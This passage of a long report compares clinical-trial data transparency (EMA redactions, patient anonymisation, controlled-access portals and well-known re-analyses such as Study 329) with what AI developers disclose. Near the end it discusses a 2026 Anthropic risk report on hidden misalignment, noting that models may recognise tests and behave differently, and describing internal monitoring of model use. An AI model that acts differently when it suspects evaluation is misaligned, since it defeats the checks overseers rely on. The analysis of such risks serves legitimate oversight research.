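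In 2015, EFPIA asked EMA to accept the integrity of an ongoing study as a ground for redaction. By 2023, EMA allowed companies to propose extra redactions where publication could reveal which participants were receiving which treatment. The May 2025 guidance introduced rules for temporarily redacting interim results from trials that are still blinded when EMA publishes the report. Certara, a company that advises drug makers, describes these "blinding redactions" as a separate type.

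Redactions that protect a trial's blinding are no longer needed once the trial is unblinded. Commercial redactions have no set end, even when they hide a plan that the company will announce within a year or two. An AI developer could set an end for some of its redactions, such as those that hide a weakness it expects to fix, by stating in the report which event will end each one. Outsiders could then ask whether that event has happened.

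### Hiding the patients

Anonymisation means changing the data so that nobody is likely to be able to identify an individual. Removing names and patient numbers is easy, but readers may still recognise someone from a combination of ordinary details, such as age, sex, country and the date of a hospital visit. EMA asks companies to imagine who might identify someone, such as a journalist interested in a famous patient, an academic who wants to prove that identification is possible, or an acquaintance who happens to read the report.

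One way to measure the risk of re-identification is to divide 1 by the number of trial participants who share the same details. If a trial includes three 71-year-old women from Finland, someone who knows that a neighbour is one of them has a one-in-three chance of picking her record, a risk of 0.33. If the company replaces the exact age with "65 to 74" and the country with "Northern Europe", the group might grow to twelve women, which would lower the risk to 1/12, or about 0.08.

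For public release, EMA's 2018 guidance recommends a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09, which a group of twelve indistinguishable patients satisfies and a group of eleven just misses. The threshold applies to the patient most at risk, not the average patient. A company may choose a different threshold if it justifies the choice. It may also skip the calculation and either rate the risk as low, medium or high, or show that nobody could single out a patient, link a patient's records or infer anything about them.

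In the first year, 43 dossiers contained details about patients. Companies mainly blacked out those details in 41 of them, which was the simplest method, and mainly replaced them with less precise ones in the other two. They calculated a numerical risk of patients being re-identified for only four dossiers, using a threshold of 0.09 each time.

As a result, readers lost some of the most useful parts of the reports. A case narrative describes what happened to one patient, often one who died or suffered a serious side effect. Without it, a researcher who suspects the drug cannot check what else the patient was taking or how soon the problem began. Companies blacked out the narratives completely in 27 of the 38 dossiers that had them. In 11 dossiers they also removed side effects throughout the study reports. For rare-disease medicines, where a few details can be enough to identify someone,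 they blacked out the narratives completely in seven of nine dossiers.

EFPIA had argued for caution because published reports stay online permanently while methods of identifying people keep improving. The worry is reasonable, since no later correction can undo a leak. But this caution kept a lot of information from readers, and EMA has since taken a firmer line. It no longer accepts the removal of whole narratives as a rule, and it expects companies to leave the names of side effects visible by default. A company that wants an exception has to justify it in an anonymisation report, which EMA publishes with the study reports. Readers can therefore see the reasons for privacy redactions, but not for commercial ones.

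In the first year, EMA received no reports that anyone had identified a patient. It had one technical failure, when a company sent a file whose black boxes were not locked, so readers could see the text underneath. A member of the public noticed the day after publication, and EMA took the documents down within hours. It judged the risk to patients negligible.

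## How do controlled-access portals give researchers patient data?

Researchers need individual participant data to answer some questions about a drug, but EMA and Health Canada do not publish it. Suppose a researcher suspects that a drug causes heart problems in older women during the first weeks of treatment. The report may have one table of heart problems and another of patients' ages and sexes, but neither shows which patients had the heart problems. To test the suspicion, the researcher has to see each patient's age, sex, starting date and diagnoses together, but a neighbour could recognise a patient from that combination.

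Controlled-access portals let approved researchers analyse patient records under a contract, usually on a computer system that stops them from copying anything. The company still removes names and other identifying details, but it can leave in more than it could in a public file. Blurring the records enough to publish them safely would make them much less useful.

People who hold trial data also like this arrangement for other reasons. *Good practice principles for sharing individual participant data* (Tudur Smith, Hopkins and colleagues, 2015) reports that publicly funded trial units surveyed in Britain preferred controlled access. The units worried about patients' privacy and inappropriate reuse, but also about the cost of preparing data and losing the chance to publish more papers themselves.

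Sharing patient data is largely voluntary for drug companies. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* that no US or EU regulation required it. The portals therefore depend on the companies' cooperation, which probably explains why companies have kept so much control over who gets which data.

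### One request, from search to publication

Vivli is a portal that opened in 2018. A research team starts by searching its catalogue, which held 8,711 studies from 59 contributors on 1 October (Vivli, 2026). The team has to choose its trials carefully, because adding one later requires a new request and takes another two to five months. It then submits a research plan and names a qualified statistician. Vivli checks that the form is complete, and the company that ran the trial checks whether it can supply the data.

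An independent panel then reviews the plan. Vivli's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) provides for a chair and three members, who together cover statistics, clinical trials, ethics, data governance and a lay perspective. They have 30 days to consider whether the research question matters to medicine, whether the planned analysis could answer it, and whether the team is competent and free of serious conflicts of interest. They can approve the request, reject it or invite a revised version, and the chair decides if they disagree.

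Meanwhile, the team's university signs a data use agreement, a contract that sets out what the researchers may do with the data. Vivli negotiated the text with its contributors and does not renegotiate it with individual researchers. After approval, the company anonymises the records, if it hasn't already, and uploads them.

Researchers log in to a remote desktop, a computer in the cloud that they operate from their own screens, unless the contributor is one of the few that allow downloads. According to Vivli's *How to Access Data for Analysis and Publication Process* (2026), the desktop comes with common statistical programs such as R and Stata, and two people can use it at a time. If the researchers discover a safety risk, they have 24 hours to tell Vivli and the company.

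Researchers submit an export request to take anything out, and Vivli needs five to seven business days to process it. They may export averages, counts, graphs and their own code, but not individual patients' records.

The team must show the companies a copy of any paper at least 30 days before submitting it to a journal. The companies may comment on the science, but the team can ignore their comments. The companies may also ask the team to delete information that the contract defines as confidential. A team that cannot publish a paper must give Vivli a summary of its findings, or of why the analysis failed, for the public website. Without this rule, dull or unwelcome results could go unreported as easily as those of the original trials once did. The agreement lasts one year, and Vivli extends it only in extenuating circumstances.

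### Four portals compared

The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project mainly handles data from Johnson & Johnson, which joined it in 2014. YODA's staff judge each request and consult outside experts if they cannot settle its scientific merit. The company may point out that someone is already doing similar research, but this is not a ground for refusal, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* (2026). YODA rejects projects that serve litigation or commercial interests. Researchers can return to the data for five years after a project ends to verify their published results and answer questions about them.

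ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) opened in 2013 and serves several companies and research funders. Companies check requests before the panel does. *Review of Requests*, a page on CSDR's website, lists what companies generally look at, including whether the patients' consent covers the project and whether the project competes with their own publication plans. Researchers cannot appeal the panel's decision.

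Project Data Sphere covers only cancer and is much more open. *A patient-level data meta-analysis of standard-of-care treatments* used records of 4,127 prostate cancer patients, which its researchers downloaded after registering and getting a proposal approved. Because access is so open, data providers have to mask or remove some demographic details before uploading anything, according to *Data Integration Innovations to Enhance Analytic Utility of Clinical Trial Content*. Companies also mostly contribute only the control group, the patients who did not receive the new drug. These records can show how a cancer progresses under existing treatment, but not whether the new drug works.

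| Portal | Who decides | What it offers | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YODA | YODA, but the company decides whether it can supply trials not yet on the platform | Over 500 trials, nearly all from Johnson & Johnson | No litigation or commercial use; downloads only as a last resort |
| CSDR | The company, then an independent panel | 3,072 studies (April 2024) | No downloads, with some exceptions; no rivalry with the company's planned papers |
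| Vivli | The company, then in many cases an independent panel | 8,711 studies (October 2026) | Patient records stay on the platform unless the contributor allows downloads |
| Project Data Sphere | The platform, for registered researchers | Over 150 cancer datasets (2021), mostly control groups | Providers mask some details before uploading |

### Who can say no?

A company has a stake in what researchers find in its data. If it can refuse requests, it can block the analysis most likely to embarrass it and give a respectable reason. An independent panel has no such stake, although companies that contribute data to Vivli pay for its panel members' time. The companies must disclose these payments and cannot overturn the panel's decisions.

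Some companies on CSDR hold a formal veto over data requests. CSDR's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) allows them to use it in exceptional circumstances, if they see a potential conflict of interest or a competitive risk. They must use it before the panel reviews the request, and CSDR publishes the company's justification. CSDR's *Metrics* (2024) lists only two vetoed requests out of 757.

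The formal veto therefore hardly matters in practice, but companies have other ways to refuse. Hopkins and colleagues asked 16 companies for data from 91 cancer trials that the companies had confirmed were eligible for sharing, and did not get the data for 21 of them. For 11 of those, the company decided by itself that the planned analysis would repeat public information or had statistical weaknesses. Some of these criticisms may have been correct, but the independent panels exist to judge a proposal's scientific quality, and Hopkins and colleagues argue that a panel should have made these decisions.

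Companies also decide which trials to list. Researchers can ask about unlisted ones, and by September 2022 CSDR had recorded such enquiries about 1,791 studies from twelve companies. The companies refused to share 1,034 (58%). GSK agreed to share 216 of 303 studies, while Eisai agreed to share 6 of 67. There can be good reasons to refuse. *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data* found that all 13 companies then on CSDR excluded trials that would be hard to anonymise, such as those on rare diseases, and that nearly all cited limits in what their patients had consented to. Even so, companies have kept far more data from researchers by controlling which trials are listed than by using their veto.

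Publishing the reasons for refusing data requests helps. YODA posts every request with its own decision and a summary of the company's assessment, and CSDR and Vivli publish outcomes with the reasons for rejection. The portals are more open about refusals than EMA is about commercial redactions.

### Requests, delays and publications

By 1 October 2026, Vivli had received 2,233 requests. It had approved 1,054 and denied 281, and researchers had withdrawn 865. (Vivli's categories overlap, so their counts add up to more than the total.) Demand has grown quickly. Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022) reported about 621 requests and 342 approvals in November 2022.

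Of the 757 proposals in CSDR's figures to April 2024, 593 passed the initial checks and the panel approved 484. Researchers signed agreements for 384, and data became available for 374. The panel is not very strict, since it approved 84% of the requests it decided. Researchers withdrew or stopped replying on 218 requests before any data was ready, nearly twice the 117 that failed the requirements, were vetoed, or were rejected or advised to resubmit by the panel. Delay probably caused some of the withdrawals, though the figures don't show how many.

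Hopkins and colleagues waited a median of 123 days for the data they received, and never less than 117. CSDR's operators say in *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics* (2020) that they cut the average time from request to access from 200 days in 2018 to 139 in 2019. The median for proposals submitted in 2021 was five months, based on only four of the 47 proposals. The initial and company checks took two months on average that year, twice as long as the panel's review. YODA aims to decide within 30 days and to provide the data within 30 days of receiving the signed agreement.

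By April 2024, 129 projects on CSDR had led to publications, which is 17% of all requests but about a third of those for which data became available. Many of the others still had access and may publish later. *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research*, from 2024, cites similar shares of requests for CSDR (18.6%) and YODA (16.8%), and 6.5% for Vivli. Vivli's figure may be low largely because the platform is newer and papers take years. Its users published two papers in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing*. The total had reached 646 by October 2026, but dividing it by the number of requests wouldn't give a comparable share, since one project may produce several papers. YODA, for example, counts 215 publications from 166 projects.

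### Checking old results or asking new questions

Some researchers request data to check a trial's original result, and others to answer a new question. *Sex-based prognosis in industry-sponsored advanced solid tumor trials* (2026), for example, pooled data from nine companies to compare how men and women with cancer fared. The team obtained data through both Vivli and YODA. Its YODA request dates from 2022, so the work took about four years.

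Reportedly, only a small minority of requests are to check an original result. Vivli's and CSDR's headline figures don't count these separately, so a total of thousands of requests is weak evidence of how often anyone has tested a company's conclusions.

The review process may discourage researchers from checking published results, because panels ask about a project's scientific rationale and a check does not offer a new idea. In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, companies withheld data on four trials because the analysis would repeat publicly available information, a standard that almost any check of a published result would fail. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* describes one team's difficulties in trying to re-analyse the main trials behind EMA's decisions. For one trial, Vivli first told the team that Pfizer did not have the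 data and referred the team to the original investigator, who no longer had any rights to the data. After that was cleared up, Pfizer refused because it thought the team's approach lacked scientific merit. YODA, by contrast, names the validation of earlier research among the purposes it accepts. An AI developer that opened its test logs through a similar portal would also have to accept validation as a purpose if it wanted outsiders to check its safety claims.

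### What researchers complain about

Agreeing contracts takes a long time. The team re-analysing EMA's trials blamed the delays on its own legal department as well as the companies, and for two datasets the whole process took more than a year. On CSDR, 64 of the 484 approved requests ended at the contract stage because the researchers withdrew, stopped replying or did not accept the terms. CSDR's *Data Sharing Agreement* page asks universities to read the template early and says the companies do not expect to negotiate. A fixed contract saves time, but researchers have to accept terms such as the company's right to use, free of charge, any invention from the research that affects its products.

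Researchers have complained about remote desktops from the start. In *Opening clinical trial data*, a team that had submitted four proposals to CSDR called the process "time consuming and demotivating" and objected that it could run only the analyses the platform allowed. CSDR's operators reply that a shared workspace lets researchers combine trials from companies that would never send each other their data. They cite a project that made 45 comparisons between epilepsy drugs, including some between drugs that no trial had tested against each other. This is a good defence when all the trials are on one portal. Restrictions on moving data make it harder to combine trials held on different portals, and CSDR itself has called for portals to work together.

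Cost is a smaller problem. CSDR and YODA charge researchers nothing. Vivli's standard desktop is free for 365 days and then costs $12 a day. A more powerful desktop is free for only 90 days and then costs $25 a day, or $6,875 over the rest of the first year. That could matter to a team without a grant, particularly as the free period keeps running while the team waits for more data.

The more serious complaint is that trials and parts of trials are missing. Hopkins and colleagues looked for data from 203 trials that had supported US approvals of cancer drugs. Only 91 were eligible for sharing, and the team obtained data from 70, or 34% of the 203. Access can also be delayed. In *Evaluation of clinical relevance of weight nadirs and weight regain*, a 2026 paper on its obesity drug tirzepatide, the company Lilly offers patient data only from six months after US and EU approval or after a journal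 has accepted the main results, whichever is later. Outside researchers therefore can't use these data to question a drug while regulators are still deciding whether to approve it.

Of the 70 datasets that Hopkins and colleagues received, 20 came without the study report, which researchers need to make sense of the data. Six lacked overall survival, the most important outcome for many cancer patients. In 12, companies had removed rare side effects or the precise terms for side effects. Contracts and locked desktops are supposed to make such heavy redaction unnecessary, but these researchers accepted the inconvenience of controlled access and still got heavily redacted data. Companies can share more than this. Two of the five companies from which the team requested more than five trials supplied all of them, with none of the key variables redacted.

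## What did re-analyses of released trial data find?

Researchers seldom request trial data to check an original result, but a few such checks have changed what doctors think of a drug. The best-known checks concern an influenza drug, an antidepressant, a protein used in spinal surgery and a diabetes drug. In each case, outsiders used evidence that the company had left out of medical journals. They rarely found calculation errors, and most disputes were about which trials, patients and outcomes to count.

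### Tamiflu and the question of who had influenza

Governments stockpiled oseltamivir (Roche's Tamiflu) in case of an influenza pandemic. Some of the drug's trials had never been published in a journal, so Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, stopped relying on journal articles. For *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014), Jefferson, Jones and colleagues instead set out to review the clinical study report of every placebo-controlled trial of oseltamivir and similar drugs. They also read regulators' comments on the trials.

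The Cochrane team concluded that oseltamivir shortened symptoms a little and caused nausea and vomiting, but found no convincing evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. In 2015, another team, which had individual participant data, published a more favourable analysis in *The Lancet*. It reported fewer hospital admissions among treated patients with confirmed influenza.

The trials enrolled people with flu-like symptoms, some of whom did not have influenza. If the drug shortened influenza by 24 hours, did nothing for other illnesses, and two-thirds of the patients had influenza, the average benefit across all patients would be 16 hours. The 24-hour figure is more useful to a doctor who can test patients on the spot, and the 16-hour figure to one who has to treat anyone with a fever and a cough.

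The two sides also disagree about how the drug works. According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, the Cochrane group attributes the benefit to a non-specific effect, while Roche-sponsored investigators attribute it to an effect on the virus. If the Cochrane group is right, there is less reason to exclude the uninfected patients from the analysis.

Most analysts now accept that oseltamivir shortens symptoms in otherwise healthy adults and adolescents by up to a day. Its effect on severe influenza is less certain because there are no randomised trials of severe outcomes to combine. Observational studies, which compare patients whom doctors chose to treat with patients they did not, suggest that it prevents deaths among the severely ill. On that basis, *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* recommends giving it to hospital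 patients and keeping the stockpiles. Observational evidence is weaker than trial evidence because the treated patients may have differed from the untreated ones in other ways. Access to Roche's files could not supply the missing trial data because Roche's trials never collected it.

### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents with major depression in a trial called Study 329. For eight weeks, 93 patients took paroxetine, 95 took the older antidepressant imipramine, and 87 took a placebo. Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi, 2015). The FDA never approved the drug for this age group, but US doctors wrote over two million prescriptions for children and adolescents in one year, according to Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis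 of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015).

In 2013, a group of researchers asked GSK whether it would publish a corrected account. GSK stood by the article, so the researchers re-analysed the trial themselves. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) concluded that paroxetine was neither effective nor safe in these patients.

The re-analysis's main effectiveness figures matched those in the company's study report. Patients' scores on a standard depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference was 1.6 points, and the protocol treated a difference of 4 as large enough to matter to patients. If neither drug in the trial had any effect, differences at least as large as those among the two drug groups and the placebo group would arise by chance about 20% of the time (p =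 0.20).

Keller and colleagues had based their claim of effectiveness on four other outcomes that were not in the protocol, the only ones on which paroxetine did significantly better. The study report contained tests of 28 outcome variables. With that many tests, some could easily look significant by chance, so four unplanned successes are unconvincing.

Nine of the original investigators replied in a letter, which Healy (2015), one of the re-analysts, published with an answer in *Study 329*. They said they had added the outcomes before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug, because specialists had come to doubt that the main scale suited young people. The study report mentions an analysis plan written about two months before the drug assignments were revealed. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never received it. If it exists, it would remove much of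 the suspicion that someone picked the outcomes after seeing the results, but it would not change the result on the outcomes the company originally chose.

#### How suicidal behaviour became "emotional lability"

During a trial, doctors describe each side effect in their own words. The company then assigns a standard term to each description and counts the terms. SmithKline Beecham's dictionary put suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability", which sounds more like moodiness. Keller and colleagues then grouped these events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system".

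Grouping headaches and dizziness with other nervous-system events hid a large difference between paroxetine and placebo. The 2001 article listed 115 nervous-system events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than two to one. Headaches and dizziness made up 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, the counts are 61 and 15, a ratio of about four to one.

Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' original wording with a newer dictionary that has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They found more patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour than the company had.

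| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 re-analysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, chance could easily explain the difference between paroxetine and placebo in the 2001 article (p ≈ 0.21), but it is a less likely explanation for the difference in the re-analysis (p ≈ 0.02). Counting a handful of patients differently therefore turned a result that a reader might ignore into one that should worry a doctor. How to classify some of those patients was a judgement call. The re-analysis also included events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug, and Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that other reasonable choices would give different totals.

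The original investigators replied that it was unfair to criticise them for using an older dictionary, because the newer one wasn't available when they did the study. This explains the vague term, but not why the headaches, which the study report had listed elsewhere, were grouped with the suicidal events. The investigators also objected that the re-analysts demanded statistical significance for benefits but ran no significance tests on harms. Healy answered that no trial is designed to detect harms well, so a non-significant difference does not show that a drug is safe. That's true, but for the same reason Study 329 alone could not establish how dangerous paroxetine was.

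In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting paroxetine unlawfully for adolescents. The journal left the 2001 article unmarked until 2025, when it added an expression of concern shortly after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher. By then, other papers had cited the article 451 times (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). A judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026, and the journal's review was still under way the following week (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026). Researchers who combine antidepressant trials still have to decide how to handle older trials like this one. Gong, Zeng and colleagues set out to measure how much trials with serious data problems affect the overall estimates (*Comparative efficacy of antidepressants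 for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, 2026).

### Two teams, one set of data

When one team re-analyses a trial and gets a different answer, readers can't easily tell whether the data or the team's choices produced it. Giving the same data to two teams is one way to find out.

Medtronic sold rhBMP-2, a protein that surgeons used to make bones in the spine grow together. After a controversy about side effects, including cancer, the company agreed in August 2011 to have outsiders review its evidence through Yale's YODA Project. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* describes how YODA invited applications and chose two teams, one from Oregon Health & Science University and one from the University of York. The teams agreed on common aims so that their results would be comparable, but each wrote its own protocol.

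The two teams published their re-analyses in 2013 and agreed on the main points. Neither found that rhBMP-2 gave patients a meaningful advantage over a graft of their own bone, although the York team found that the bones fused more often with rhBMP-2. Both looked for an increase in cancer, but too few patients had developed it to settle the question. The teams' agreement made it hard for Medtronic to dismiss the findings as one hostile team's opinion, or for critics to say that the company had picked a friendly team.

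The arrangement costs twice as much and requires a company to give up control over who does the work. It might be more affordable for AI tests, since a second team could re-score saved test logs much faster than it could review years of surgical trials.

### Rosiglitazone and rare heart attacks

In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GSK, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data on paroxetine in children, as *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts. GSK settled and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. In 2007, the researchers Nissen and Wolski used these summaries to examine another GSK drug, rosiglitazone, which lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes.

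A meta-analysis of rosiglitazone pooled the results of 42 trials with 27,847 patients. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98% higher. If 6 in 1,000 patients would otherwise have had a heart attack, a 43% increase means between 8 and 9 in 1,000 would have one on the drug. Deaths from heart disease also appeared to rise, but chance could more easily explain that result (p = 0.06). In July 2007, advisers to the FDA voted 20 to 3 that the evidence indicated an increased risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*. The FDA added a prominent warning to the drug's label that year.

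Other researchers doubted the statistics. The trials had not been designed to study heart disease, and Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, pointed out that results based on so few events can vary a lot with the method. In a hypothetical trial with 100 patients per group, one patient on the drug has a heart attack and nobody in the other group does. Calculating the odds ratio means dividing by zero, so statisticians often add a small number to every count first. Adding 0.5 makes the drug appear to triple the odds of a heart attack, while adding 0.1 makes it appear to multiply them by 11. Statisticians can also leave the trial out. Small trials like this carry little weight individually, but a meta-analysis of a rare event may include many of them. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that with some alternative corrections, the increase in heart attacks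 was no longer statistically significant.

RECORD, a trial that the European regulator had requested in 2000, was a better test. It followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that patients on rosiglitazone were about as likely as the others to die of heart disease or go to hospital with it (a hazard ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no difference). For heart attacks alone, the ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63.

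Some critics distrusted RECORD too. At the FDA's request, the Duke Clinical Research Institute reassessed the trial's events and confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. The FDA, which had severely restricted the drug in 2010, lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. RECORD's results are reassuring about heart disease in general, but their confidence interval for heart attacks includes the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had reported, so the trial doesn't settle whether they were wrong about heart attacks.

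Searching trial registers doesn't usually change results this much. *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* (2022) added 29 missed trials to 20 existing meta-analyses, and on average the results changed little.

### How often does the conclusion change?

Four famous cases are weak evidence about ordinary trials. *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (Ebrahim and colleagues, 2014) looked for every published re-analysis that used individual participant data to address the same question as the original trial, and found only 37. Thirteen of these (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original about which patients doctors should treat, or how many.

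Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) got a much more reassuring result in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*. They took all 37 eligible trials from *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which both required researchers to share their data. They obtained usable data for 17 and fully reproduced the main results of 14. Two others had small errors that did not affect the conclusion, and one article did not explain its methods well enough for them to repeat the analysis.

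*Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* reports that researchers could get data for only 10 of 62 main trials behind EMA decisions, but their re-analyses confirmed the conclusions of all ten. They did find one misleading presentation, in a trial of the antidepressant esketamine. The protocol allowed testing the lower dose only if the higher one worked. The higher dose failed, but the published article presented a result for the lower dose.

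The share of re-analyses that change the conclusion is about a third in one study and zero in two others. Much of the gap probably comes from how each study's trials were selected. Contested trials attract re-analysis because few people would read thousands of pages of patient records about a trial that everyone trusts. Journals then filter the results again. Ioannidis, who worked on both the 2014 and the 2018 study, said in Conger (2014), *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers*, that re-analyses with exactly the same results as the original would be very hard to publish. Suppose 100 teams re-analyse trials and 10 reach a new conclusion. If journals publish 8 of those 10 but only 14 of the 90 confirmations, 36% of published re-analyses will have changed the conclusion, compared with 10% of all re-analyses.

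Naudet and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing trials without regard to controversy, but their sample has the opposite bias, because researchers who are confident in their results may be more willing to share data. If the conclusions of all 20 trials without usable data and the one unclear article had been wrong, the share of wrong conclusions would have been 57% instead of zero. The two studies together checked only 26 trials with available data, and finding no contradictions among them is compatible with a true contradiction rate of up to about 11%.

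Their test was also lenient. They started from cleaned and coded data, looked only at the main outcomes, and repeated the published analysis. Study 329 might well have passed, because the company had calculated its main outcomes correctly. Naudet and colleagues mention it as a case where the problems arose in earlier steps. Similarly, an outsider who recalculates an AI model's average score from a developer's spreadsheet would not notice if the developer had marked some dangerous responses as harmless.

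Trial data has remained difficult to obtain. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials in three leading journals. Trial researchers declared in 334 of the articles that they would share data, but only two sets of patient data were publicly available on a journal's website. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 surgical trials from before a new data-sharing policy with 65 from after it, and found no association between the policy and sharing.

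Re-analyses of other kinds of research may match the original results less well. *Assessing the reproducibility of American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement* (2025) repeated 11 studies of joint replacement that used a large database of surgical records, and the conclusions of seven changed. Of 268 odds ratios, 34 switched from harmful to protective or the reverse. These were observational studies, in which researchers have to decide which patients to include, and in one case the number of patients differed by 48% between the original and the repeat. AI developers may have some of the same freedom in their evaluations, unless they fix in advance which attempts count.

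### How much access each finding required

Re-analysts made some of their most damaging findings without patient data, using documents that a company or regulator could publish with little risk to patients.

| Finding | Least access that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Rosiglitazone may cause heart attacks | Summary results of unpublished trials |
| Paroxetine failed on its planned outcomes | The protocol and the study report |
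| Tamiflu's benefit was modest across all trials | Study reports, including those of unpublished trials |
| More patients on paroxetine became suicidal than the article stated | A list of each patient's side effects in the doctors' own words |
| A further 23 side effects on paroxetine were missing from the company's list | The forms that doctors filled in for each patient |
| rhBMP-2 had little advantage over a bone graft | Individual participant data, for the fullest check |

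A regulator's reviews can be enough to challenge a journal article. In November 2026 the psychiatrist Kevin Kennedy published a letter about the antidepressant Auvelity. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, he describes spending over 200 hours on FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings, and argues that a trial the FDA had judged negative appeared in a leading journal as a clear success.

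For Study 329, the most detailed records added relatively few side effects to the count. The team had already counted 481 on paroxetine from listings in the study report's appendices, which GSK had put on its website. GSK also gave the team about 77,000 pages of patients' forms through a remote desktop, which was so slow that only one person could do most of the reading. The team therefore checked the forms of only 93 of the 275 patients, and at least 1,000 pages of those forms were missing. It found 23 more side effects on paroxetine.

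EMA doesn't publish such listings with its study reports. Someone who relied on EMA's website could discover that a company had changed its outcomes, but not that it had recorded suicidal behaviour under a vague term. To catch similar relabelling in an AI developer's results, an outsider would need at least a sample of the model's responses and the developer's labels for them.

### The fear of hostile re-analysis

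Opponents of sharing trial data have worried about false alarms and about "rogue" re-analysis by amateurs or people with conflicts of interest, according to Science Codex's *Reanalyses of data from randomized clinical trials can lead to different conclusions*. A false alarm could frighten patients away from a drug that helps them.

The re-analysis of Study 329 comes close to what they feared. Le Noury and colleagues disclosed in their article that Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid another team member to analyse documents for a class action. The team had also formed partly because its members doubted the original article.

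But these researchers took precautions that made their work easy to check. They submitted a plan to GSK, which approved it in December 2013, and mostly followed the company's own protocol. They coded the side effects without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They also published the data and a 61-page record of their steps. The original investigators could therefore challenge specific decisions, and readers could judge those decisions without trusting either side's motives.

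Rosiglitazone is a better example of possible harm from releasing data. Nissen and Wolski's result depended on a few rare events, and regulators restricted the drug for years before deciding the danger was smaller than they had feared. Some patients probably gave up a treatment that suited them. But Nissen and Wolski worked from summaries, which don't show when each patient had a heart attack or let anyone check the diagnosis. Full patient records would have allowed a more reliable analysis, and other researchers could have checked it sooner. Since the summaries were already public, keeping the full records closed made a false alarm more likely in this case.

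The broader evidence doesn't suggest that critics are using re-analysis to attack good drugs. Of the 13 re-analyses in the 2014 study that changed a conclusion, nine implied that doctors should treat more patients and only one that they should treat fewer. Of all 37 re-analyses, 32 included at least one of the original researchers, so most of the re-analysts were hardly hostile. But only five came from entirely independent teams, which is too few to show that hostile re-analysis would be harmless if data were easy to get.

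## What do AI developers publish, and what does the law let them withhold?

A drug company has to persuade EMA before it can redact a sentence in a clinical study report. AI developers write their own safety arguments and usually decide for themselves when to publish them and what to redact. California, New York and the EU now require large developers to write some of these documents, but no official approves the redactions before publication.

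### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August that covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 30 days between those dates are the most the company's policy allows. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

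A reader can learn a good deal from the table of contents alone, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses its claims as headings. The part on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, has eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
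- Experience with adversarially designed training makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training these particular models went through produced it.
- Anthropic's tests of the models' behaviour make it "unlikely".

Readers can question whether these four lines of evidence justify "very unlikely" even if they can't see the hidden evidence. Suppose each line alone would divide the odds of hidden misalignment by three. If the four are independent, together they divide the odds by 81 (3⁴). But if they all depend on models behaving the same way whether or not they suspect a test, they could all fail at once, and the true reduction might be little more than threefold. Anthropic says in the section's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

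Anthropic also wrote about its safeguards, the subject a developer has most reason to keep quiet about. An appendix describes how the company monitors internal use of its models, with sections on how well the automated monitoring performed in evaluations and on its "important limitations".

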